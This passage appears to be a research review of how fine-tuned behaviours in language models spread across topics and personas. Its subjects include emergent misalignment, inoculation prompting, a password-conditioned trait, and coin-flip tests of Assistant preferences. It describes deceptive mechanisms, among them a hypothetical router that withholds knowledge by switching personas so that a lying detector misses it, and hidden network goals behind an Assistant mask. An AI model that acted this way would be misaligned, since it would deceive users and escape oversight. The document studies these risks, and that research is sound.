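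The unwanted trait then appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it. This held in all six set-ups, even for types of prompt that the training hadn't included. A control used the same examples, repeated equally often, but put the inoculation prompt on all of them. It was worse at suppressing the unwanted trait and at keeping the wanted one, so the way examples were paired with prompts had its own effect. Results were also worse on average when the clean examples all had the same helpful-assistant prompt instead of varied ones, and in one set-up they were worse than with standard inoculation.

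The team also made the condition very specific. They extended the inoculation prompt to say that it applied only when a certain password was present, and added clean examples with wrong passwords. The right password brought out much more of the unwanted trait than any wrong or altered one.

Riché and colleagues use extra weights as the condition instead of a prompt. They train a small set of weights to produce the unwanted trait, attach it to the model, and keep it fixed while a second set learns from the mixed data. They then discard the first set. If the trait has become conditional on those weights, no user can supply the condition. The simplest version left none of the surprising triggers that inoculation prompts had left in the same three set-ups, though the model also learned less of the wanted trait. Random weights of the same size did not have this benefit, so the extra weights have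 to produce a trait.

Both teams' results cover only the prompts they tried. Riché and colleagues also had an automated auditor hold 20 conversations with each model to look for other triggers, and it found none beyond those that already worked on the original model. Such an auditor might well miss the fish unless one of its conversations turned to the sea.

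## How far a trained behaviour spreads from one topic to others

A model that gives harmful answers only about the sea is at one extreme, and a model that gives them about everything is at the other. A model trained to give bad medical advice often falls in between, giving some bad advice about home repairs too, but less of it. Its behaviour is only partly attached to medicine, and researchers can measure how strongly.

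*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares how often a model shows a behaviour on the subject of its training data (in-domain) and on other subjects (out-of-domain). The in-domain rate largely predicts the out-of-domain rate, and roughly the same relationship holds across different models.

### From one rate to another

The researchers fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained some copies to give dangerous advice about either medicine or extreme sports, such as telling a beginner skateboarder to start on the biggest stairs without protective gear. They tested these copies on the other subject and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social life. They trained other copies to agree with whatever the user believes (sycophancy), using either legal or medical questions. They tested these on the other subject and on finance,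 security and sport. This makes 18 pairs of training and test subjects.

For each pair, the team trained many copies of the model with different settings. They varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, by a factor of a million. Another model judged the answers.

Each copy gives one point on a graph, with its in-domain rate on one axis and its out-of-domain rate on the other. Rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the points tend to bend near the ends. The probit transform stretches the ends out. It replaces a rate $p$ with the position on a bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle:

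$$z = \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The last 14 points of that climb therefore count as much as the 34 before them. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) used this transform to compare the accuracy of classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar data, and found much straighter lines with it than without. Mukherjee and colleagues found that their points also lie close to a line:

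$$z_{\text{OOD}} = \alpha + \beta\, z_{\text{ID}}$$

The slope $\beta$ is the change in the out-of-domain rate, in these stretched units, for each one-unit change in the in-domain rate. The intercept $\alpha$ gives the out-of-domain rate when the in-domain rate is 50%. If a behaviour spread completely, $\beta$ would be 1 and $\alpha$ would be 0. If it stayed on its own topic, $\beta$ would be 0 and the out-of-domain rate would stay where it was before training. The team repeated one set of fits for dangerous advice with three scoring methods. The slope was between 0.56 and 0.70, and the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation.

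### Learning less or spreading less

Most training settings change how strongly a model learns a behaviour, but have little effect on how much it spreads to other topics relative to that strength. With a lower learning rate or shorter training, a model trained to give dangerous medical advice gives less dangerous advice about DIY, but mainly because it has learned the medical behaviour less strongly. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, also hardly changes the relative spread.

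The same is true of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to them:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $B$ is a tall, thin matrix, $A$ is a short, wide one, and $s$ is a fixed scale. The rank is the number of columns in $B$, and a low rank limits how the addition can change the network. Mukherjee and colleagues tried ranks from 1 to 256, as well as full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Slopes differed by at most 0.13 across ranks and across values of weight decay.

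The choice of layers matters more. Training only the first three layers on medical advice gave a slope of 0.63 for DIY advice, while training only the last three gave 0.37.

Here is an example in percentages, using the real slopes and invented intercepts. Suppose the original model gives dangerous advice 2.3% of the time on both subjects, so that both $z$ values are −2. A copy with almost no training should behave like the original, so both lines should pass through this point, which gives an $\alpha$ of −0.74 for the first three layers and −1.26 for the last three. Now suppose training raises the rate of dangerous medical advice to 84%, so that $z_{\text{ID}}$ is 1. With the first three layers, $z_{\text{OOD}}$ is −0.74 + 0.63 = −0.11, so the model gives dangerous advice on the other subject 46% of the time. With the last three, $z_{\text{OOD}}$ is −1.26 + 0.37 = −0.89, or 19%.

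| Dangerous medical advice | DIY, first three layers trained | DIY, last three layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 16% | 9% | 5% |
| 50% | 23% | 10% |
| 84% | 46% | 19% |
| 97.7% | 70% | 30% |

The two versions differ little in their out-of-domain rates until the model has learned the behaviour well. Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of real copies whose in-domain rates were within two points of each other. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 2 points. Among the 376 with in-domain rates of at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points.

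The effect of depth may be a general feature of fine-tuning, so it does not establish that early layers hold the character and late layers hold the topic. The team also trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer reading questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. Early layers again gave steeper slopes, although there was no bad character to learn.

Sycophancy also doesn't fit that conclusion, because it spread almost completely at either depth. This may be partly because agreeing is much the same on any subject, while dangerous advice about wiring requires different knowledge from dangerous advice about insulin. The wording of the questions may also have contributed. In both sycophancy examples that Mukherjee and colleagues print, the user gives a name and then states a belief. If the test questions have the same form, a model could learn to agree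 whenever it sees that form, which would look like a trait that holds across subjects.

Layer depth affects steering differently from training. Mukherjee and colleagues took a direction for dangerous advice from a fine-tuned model and added it to the original model, one layer at a time. The direction had the most effect in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend from early layers to late ones. So the layers where a direction most easily produces a behaviour don't explain how far the behaviour spreads when training changes the weights there. They leave the reason open.

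Changes to early layers can also bypass a penalty meant to prevent emergent misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised a set of misalignment features at layer 20 while fine-tuning a 32-layer model. This prevented emergent misalignment at first, but the misalignment returned with longer training, even when only the layers up to 20 could change.

### Predicting a model that was left out

If the same line relates in-domain to out-of-domain rates in all models, a developer could fit it on some models and use it to predict another model's out-of-domain rates. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its out-of-domain rates from its in-domain ones. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the model's average out-of-domain rate.

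| | Dangerous advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median $R^2$ | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with a negative $R^2$ | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Typical error | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |

The line is a rough guide, not accurate enough to use as a safety test. An error of 10 percentage points is small if the true rate is 60%, but too large for a developer who wants to know whether a model gives dangerous advice 1% or 5% of the time.

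The figures also depend on what counts as bad. Following the team's own instructions, the judge labelled 25.4% of the 547,156 answers unsafe. Under the usual scoring for emergent misalignment, 4.3% of the same answers counted as misaligned. The relationship was close to linear under both measures. But much of what spreads from medicine to DIY must be reckless advice rather than open malice, and a model can give reckless advice without having become malicious.

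The relationship may not be linear for every kind of training data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relationship between two accuracies stayed curved, even after the probit transform, when the data contained spurious correlations (clues that happen to go with the right answer). A mixture of poisoned fish recipes and safe recipes contains such a clue. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only on examples of the behaviour, so we may learn little from their slopes about a model that has learned when to behave well.

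After narrow fine-tuning, some questions bring out more misalignment than others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before this fine-tuning partly predicts how aligned its answers to them will be afterwards.

### Many topics, one format

All the questions about medicine, DIY and finance went to the Assistant in a chat, so a slope near 1 would be consistent with the behaviour being attached to the persona, to the chat format or to the network as a whole. A slope near 0 would be more informative, because it would suggest that the behaviour is attached to the topic.

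Slopes in between are harder to interpret. A slope of 0.63 could mean that the Assistant has become somewhat reckless about everything, or very reckless about subjects that resemble medicine. It could also mean that a cue in the medical questions also appears in some of the DIY questions.

Researchers could use the same method to help separate persona from format by plotting the rate of dangerous medical advice in stories requested in a chat against the rate in ordinary replies. A slope near 1 would suggest that the behaviour is tied to the chat format, and a shallower slope would suggest that it is tied to the persona.

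### Moving a misalignment direction between models

If misalignment spreads through something that was in the network before fine-tuning, related models should have it too. Drake and Eberstadt tested this with the transplant mentioned earlier, which made 2.8% of answers misaligned in a version of Qwen2.5-32B that shared only its pretraining with the source. They fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions on insecure code. For each, they computed a direction, which is the difference in average activity between misaligned and aligned answers. They then added the direction from the instruction-tuned version to the raw base model, and the direction from the base version to an instruction-tuned model that had learned only secure code.

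Random directions of the same size made only about 1.1% of answers misaligned. On 20 new questions, the direction raised the base model's rate of misaligned answers from 3.8% to 6.3%, while a random direction gave 3.4%. These effects are small and come only from runs with enough misaligned answers to compute a direction. Drake and Eberstadt left out one run because it produced only one misaligned answer.

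If the base model can use the direction, post-training did not have to create it along with the Assistant. But the base model's prompts still labelled each question "User:" and each answer "Assistant:", so they included a speaker resembling the Assistant.

Other results make it seem unlikely that every version of the model contains the same latent misaligned persona. The same direction had no effect on the original instruction-tuned model, which gave no misaligned answers out of 800. A second direction, which Drake and Eberstadt built from evil and ethical system prompts in that model, made 11.5% of its answers misaligned.

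Directions from different training subjects also had little in common. After correcting for the ways the model's activity generally varies most, the similarity between the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice was 0.27, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the other five pairs among code, medicine, finance and sport, it was 0.12 or less. Directions from repeated runs on insecure code had a similarity of 0.75 to 0.84. Nadaf reports that in the 14-billion-parameter version, four unrelated subjects share one core set of directions. These findings can both be true if the shared part is small, but the correction also makes a large difference. Without it, the similarity between finance and sport was 0.57 rather than 0.12 or less.

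### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt also found that the method of fine-tuning can decide whether misalignment spreads at all. These are the rates of misaligned answers for the instruction-tuned model, using LoRA at rank 32:

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

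The figures for code combine four training runs, and those for medical advice come from one. LoRA on insecure code moved the model's activity much further towards the misalignment direction than full fine-tuning did. On the main measure, full fine-tuning moved it away from that direction.

Their explanation is that a small LoRA addition can't easily learn a new way to produce insecure code, so training relies on the misaligned persona, a character who would write it, whereas full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn a new way. As evidence, they nudged the original model along the misalignment direction and found that it predicted insecure code better, much as GPT-4o predicted wrong advice better with its toxic persona feature turned up. The same nudge made almost no difference in the fully fine-tuned model. However, it improved the original model's predictions of secure code about 70%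 as much as its predictions of insecure code, so most of the benefit was unrelated to security flaws.

The "no spread" result for full fine-tuning also needs qualifying. The fully fine-tuned model answered 702 of 800 general questions with code, so its coding habit had spread to most of them, leaving few prose answers in which misalignment could appear. When trained with a lower learning rate, it gave 429 coherent prose answers, of which 1.6% were misaligned, compared with over 6% for LoRA. Full fine-tuning therefore still produced less misalignment than LoRA, but the difference is smaller than the table suggests.

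Mukherjee and colleagues measured how dangerous advice on one subject relates to dangerous advice on another, over many training settings, and found that LoRA and full fine-tuning lie on nearly the same line. This seems to contradict Drake and Eberstadt's result, but Drake and Eberstadt counted misaligned answers to general questions, mostly at a single setting for each method. Both teams used the same collection of bad medical advice, and on that data their results agree that misbehaviour spread widely under either method. The apparent disagreement comes only from insecure code, which Mukherjee and colleagues didn't use.

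Code may be a real exception to the line, on which models that show more of the trained behaviour also show more spread. When Drake and Eberstadt raised the LoRA rank from 1 to 64 at one learning rate, insecure code rose unevenly from 1.4% to 5.4%, but misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 1.3%. Rank may not be the only cause, because at a lower learning rate the rank-1 model learned nothing and the rank-64 model was the more misaligned of the two. The pattern also didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, where misaligned answers stayed at about 2% or below at every rank.

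*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a similar split by stopping training early. A model trained on insecure code could learn the task before it became broadly misaligned, but a model trained on bad medical advice became misaligned as it learned the task. This makes sense if bad medical advice is already close to what counts as misaligned in the tests, while writing insecure code is a separate skill that a model can learn with or without a change of character.

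The two kinds of data also need different remedies. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the misalignment direction from the model's activations during LoRA training on insecure code, misaligned prose answers fell to 2.0%, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. When they instead subtracted a fixed amount of the direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment in the finished model rose from 19% to 28%, and in the 7-billion-parameter model from 24% to 50%. They suggest that the network compensates by moving further along the direction, which increases misalignment once the subtraction stops.

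Nadaf prevented misalignment from harmful advice altogether by removing all activity along the chosen directions, which leaves the network no way to compensate along them. Blocking those directions only in the weight updates had almost no effect, with 26.6% of answers still misaligned.

### The training objective

Training can also change a model's apparent character when nothing in the data is bad. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity with six training objectives, the quantities that training tries to minimise. They measured persona drift by counting how often a model chose answers that fit the "Dark Triad" traits of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

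Up to a few hundred thousand tokens of training, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics began to endorse these traits more often under ordinary fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and inoculation prompting. Two other objectives produced virtually no drift. One, called ORPO, combines ordinary fine-tuning with a preference for safe replies over unsafe ones. The other adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions:

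$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here $p$ is the model in training, $p_0$ is the original, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart their predictions are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty would limit drift because it discourages the model's predictions from moving away from the original's. It resembles the penalty that kept goblins from spreading between characters, except that it applies to the training prompts. Inoculation probably didn't help because correct solutions to maths problems contain no bad behaviour for the added request to explain.

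Every model in the study used LoRA at rank 16, so these results neither support nor contradict the findings about LoRA. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that full fine-tuning may give different results. They also measured agreement with statements about a trait absent from the training data, rather than the spread of a behaviour from one subject to another. Scores on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable, so the drift may not have affected the models' ordinary behaviour.

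Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the objectives after equal amounts of training, not equal amounts of learning, a weakness that Mukherjee and colleagues designed their lines to avoid. At 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the maths problems and the inoculated model solved 73.5%. ORPO may have protected the model's character, or the model may have drifted less partly because it learned less. Comparing drift between models with the same maths score would help to separate these explanations.

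## Claude's preferences in text the Assistant does not speak

Post-training usually trains the model only on the Assistant's replies. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude's preferences also affect what the model writes when it continues the user's message. Marks and colleagues found that when a user flips a coin to choose Claude's next task, the model predicts that the coin will land on the task Claude prefers. This shouldn't happen if the preference belongs to the Assistant persona alone.

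### The coin flip

The prompt is a message from a user who offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. In one version, heads means calculating the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and tails means writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result of the flip, so the next word is part of the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

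A model might give "heads" a higher probability regardless of which task it stands for, so Marks and colleagues made 50 versions of the prompt. They paired each of five tasks that Claude prefers with each of five that it avoids, and used each of the 25 pairs twice, swapping which task went with heads. They compared only the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", scaled to add up to 1. Claude gave its preferred outcome a substantially higher probability across these versions, while the base model it was built from typically gave each outcome about 50%.

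For the chocolate model, the equivalent would be a user who flips a coin to choose between brownies and a salad, with the coin repeatedly landing on brownies. A preference attached only to the Assistant persona, or to the Assistant's role tag, should have weakened here, because the user is speaking and the Assistant's turn hasn't begun.

However, the five tasks Claude avoids are all seriously harmful, so the result may come from an aversion to harmful text rather than from preferences between tasks in general. Using a coin flip to decide between two harmless tasks, one Claude likes and one it finds dull, would help distinguish these explanations.

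### The same coin in open models

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nguyen paired ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones and wrote four versions of each pair, varying which task came first and which went with heads. For each of the 400 prompts, Nguyen calculated

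$$q = \frac{p_{\text{heads}}}{p_{\text{heads}} + p_{\text{tails}}}$$

The probability of the harmless outcome is $q$ if heads leads to the harmless task and $1-q$ if tails does. A model that answers "heads" 70% of the time regardless of the tasks would score 70% on half the prompts and 30% on the rest, which averages 50%.

Most base models stayed close to 50%. The post-trained models mostly favoured the harmless outcome, and larger models generally did so more strongly than smaller ones in the same family. Gemma 3 4B leaned slightly the other way, which Nguyen could not explain. These are the six post-trained models that Nguyen studied most closely:

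| Model | Probability of the harmless outcome | Correlation with the Assistant's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63% | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79% | 0.47 |

For the last column, Nguyen asked each model, as the Assistant, which of the two tasks it would rather do. The models always favoured the harmless one, and the user's coin tended to be more biased for pairs of tasks where the margin was wider. This connects the coin's bias to the Assistant's own preferences, although an aversion to harmful text could produce the same correlation if that aversion grows with the harm.

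The bias also appeared without the chat template, and adding the template didn't consistently strengthen it. So the template's special tokens can't be the cause. But the prompt still describes someone giving tasks to an assistant, which may be enough to evoke the persona.

Nguyen argues that the models did not simply learn what users are like, because safety training includes many harmful requests and would then have made the harmful outcome of the coin flip more likely. Better evidence comes from models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice. The users in that training data ask ordinary questions, yet the training still changed the coin's probabilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the harmless outcome fell from about 54% to about 42% after training on bad advice about sports or finance. In Qwen 2.5 14B, it fell from over 80% to about 55%. Nguyen describes the Llama result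 as a reversal and the Qwen result as a reduction, but Llama started much closer to 50%, and Qwen's change was about twice as large.

### When the bias appears in training

OLMo 3's developers released copies of the model from each stage of post-training, so Nguyen could look for the stage that creates the bias. The base model of the chat version gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 55%. Supervised fine-tuning on sample replies hardly changed this, but direct preference optimization (DPO) raised it to about 70%.

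A separate reasoning version went through the same kinds of training but never developed the bias. Its DPO data compared stronger and weaker reasoning, while the chat version's data compared better and worse replies to users. So training on which replies are better seems to matter more for the bias than DPO itself.

The preference may not have been entirely new, though. Nguyen also checked what the network would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. In the base model's late layers, the harmless outcome reached about 65%, but the final layers cancelled most of this bias. Supervised fine-tuning removed the hidden bias, and DPO brought back a stronger one that remained in the output.

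Asvin and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar when they studied whether models recognise their own writing. They measured how uncertain a model is about the next token with the entropy of its prediction,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Llama 3.1 70B was more certain when it read its own replies than when it read other models' replies to the same questions. This held even when the researchers put the replies in the user's turn or removed the template. The base model showed no such difference.

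In OLMo 3 32B, supervised fine-tuning produced this recognition only in the Assistant's turn, and DPO extended it to the user's turn and to plain text. Asvin and Lindsey suggest that DPO may have this effect because it rewards preferred replies rather than accurate predictions. Nguyen points out the parallel with the coin flip, but the parallel may be loose because Nguyen also uses "OLMo 3 32B" for the reasoning version, which never developed the coin-flip bias.

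The recognition also occurs in personas other than the default Assistant. Five models told to be pirates or scientists were each still most certain about their own text. But in Llama, certainty was highest when the default Assistant both wrote and read the text.

### Outside a chat

A request for a poem about cats had the opposite result to the coin flip. Without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the request as a notebook file. Marks and colleagues report that this is typical, and that post-trained models write very similarly to base models outside chats. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject when continuing a document of instructions for making a biological weapon, even outside a chat.

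The Assistant's eagerness to help thus seems to disappear outside a chat, while its aversion to serious harm remains. This may be because developers train especially hard against serious harm. The cat prompt is also a weak test of most preferences, because they have no bearing on notebook metadata.

*What would it mean if assistants are privileged*, a post from Eleos, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, describes the author's informal attempts to have two open models continue users' messages. Qwen 3 32B could write convincingly as a user, and it continued dangerous messages much more readily than it would write such content in its own replies. But the user text it wrote sometimes slipped into the style of its private reasoning, with phrases such as "Hmm". Gemma 4 31B often repeated one word endlessly or began answering as the Assistant in the middle of the user's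 turn.

The post distinguishes between a style that has spread too far and what it calls "agentic spillovers", where the Assistant's interests shape text that belongs to someone else. It suggests that the coin flip may be an agentic spillover. Qwen's "Hmm" would only be a matter of style, which is little evidence of where a goal is attached.

The Assistant's point of view can also be present before its turn begins. The post quotes an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) in which a user mentions taking a painkiller. When the dose was far too high, the post-trained model's internal activity represented words such as "dangerous" while it was still reading the user's sentence, whereas the base model's represented words such as "pain" and "feels". Danilov and colleagues likewise found features that can bring the Assistant into a role-play, but only when the researchers turned them up during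 part of a user's message. A model preparing its reply would naturally represent the Assistant's point of view while reading the user's message, so these results don't show that the Assistant changes what the model expects the user to write, though they make it easier to see how it could.

### Three explanations and three views of the network

Marks and colleagues give three possible explanations for the coin flip:

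- **Persona leakage:** Training made the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes, or in every character it plays. The preference still comes from the Assistant.
- **A preference in the network:** The network itself has come to prefer what the Assistant prefers.
- **Favourable stories:** The network has learned to predict that events go the way the Assistant would like, much as a reader of detective novels expects the detective to solve the case.

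These reflect a broader disagreement about whether understanding the Assistant is enough to understand the whole model. On the shoggoth view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the network wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own goals, which could be quite unlike human ones. In an unusual situation, it might drop the mask and pursue them openly, so a developer could understand the Assistant perfectly and still be surprised by the model. Marks and colleagues count the cat poem as evidence against strong versions of this view, because post-trained models usually show no more sign of coherent goals outside chats than base models do.

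In the operating-system view, only characters have goals. The network runs the Assistant roughly as a computer runs a program, and has no goals of its own. In the strictest version, a post-trained model still only predicts text, which is hard to reconcile with the uneven coin-flip result. A looser version allows small additions, such as a filter that blocks certain content. A filter that made harmful tasks less likely in any text could explain both the coin flip and the change of subject in the weapons document, without any goal outside the Assistant.

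Some features appear only after post-training, which is further evidence against the strictest version. In one comparison by Minder and colleagues, these features made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether such features extend the Assistant or represent something learned from scratch. The percentage is a poor guide to their importance, since even a few could matter a great deal if they are active in every conversation.

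### A goal in the choice of persona

On the router view, which lies between the other two, post-training can create a simple mechanism that chooses which persona writes the reply. For example, a network trained to keep users engaged might learn to estimate how bored the user is and switch personas when boredom gets too high. None of the personas needs to care about keeping the user's attention, because the switching serves that goal. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be much less sophisticated than the personas, and perhaps to fail in situations unlike its training. It also could act only through a persona.

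The deception example works the same way. A base model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could do this by writing as a dishonest Alice who pretends not to know. It could also write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone asks about the Olympics. Bob truthfully answers that he doesn't know, so the model withholds information it has without any persona lying.

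A detector trained to recognise a lying character could easily miss this. The four tests would also be misleading, because the denial would fade when the topic changed and so look like an ordinary habit attached to the Olympics. Models can learn such switches. GPT-4.1, for example, learned to adopt a Hitler persona in response to formatting tags. But a fixed switch is closer to a habit than a goal. The engagement example requires the network to keep track of the user and choose among personas accordingly, and Marks and colleagues present it as a possibility rather than an observation.

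Goals outside any persona are possible in principle. Networks that start from random settings have learned to play chess and Go extremely well through reinforcement learning, with no human characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues therefore expect much larger amounts of post-training to create more opportunities for such goals in language models. But they hadn't noticed their persona account getting worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

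### One set of preferences or many?

If a single agent were behind every mask, some of its preferences might show through whichever persona the model adopted. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and used the choices to give each task a score for how much the model preferred it. They then looked for a direction $w$ that predicts this score from the model's internal activity $x$:

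$$\hat{\mu} = w^{\top}x + b$$

They found the direction using the default Assistant's choices and tested it on other personas, including an evil one. The evil persona's preferences were slightly opposed to the Assistant's, with a correlation of −0.15. If the direction represented only what the Assistant likes, its predictions should have had a similarly negative correlation with the evil persona's choices. Instead, the correlation was +0.24, which is weak but positive.

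Steering gave a clearer result. The researchers pushed one task along the direction and the other against it. On average across six personas, the chance of choosing a task was about 95% when they pushed it along the direction and about 5% when they pushed it against the direction. So the direction seems to represent, at least in part, what the current persona prefers. Personas with opposite preferences can still use some of the same mechanisms to represent them.

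Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a set of preferences that influences every persona. This counts somewhat against the shoggoth view, although a network might have goals that never affect a choice between everyday tasks. Another limitation is that most of the personas came from prompts. In the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, a direction found on the Assistant was almost useless for a persona that the researchers had fine-tuned to be sadistic, and the same steering methods did not work.

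### How to separate the explanations

Nguyen concludes that the coin-flip results fit both persona leakage and a preference in the network. To tell them apart, Nguyen proposes training models to have other distinct characters and checking whether the results shift toward the new character's preferences. The models trained on bad advice provide a rough version of this test, and their coin-flip results did change. But training a new character also changes the network, so a preference held in the network might change too.

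Changing the character with a system prompt would avoid this problem, because the network stays the same. One could tell the Assistant to be someone who enjoys harmful tasks and then let the user flip the coin. Nguyen also raises the question of whether the bias would survive if the coin and the tasks concerned other people. Together, the two experiments could separate all three explanations:

| Explanation | The Assistant plays someone who enjoys harmful tasks | The coin decides a task for someone else, with no assistant involved |
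|---|---|---|
| Persona leakage | bias reverses | bias stays |
| Preference in the network | bias stays | bias stays |
| Favourable stories | bias reverses | bias fades |

Much of the Assistant remains active during role-play, so the bias might shrink instead of reversing, even if it comes entirely from the persona. Running the first experiment with both prompted and trained characters would help. Both experiments should also include pairs of harmless tasks that differ only in how much the character likes them. Otherwise, a simple filter against harmful text would give the same results as a preference in the network.
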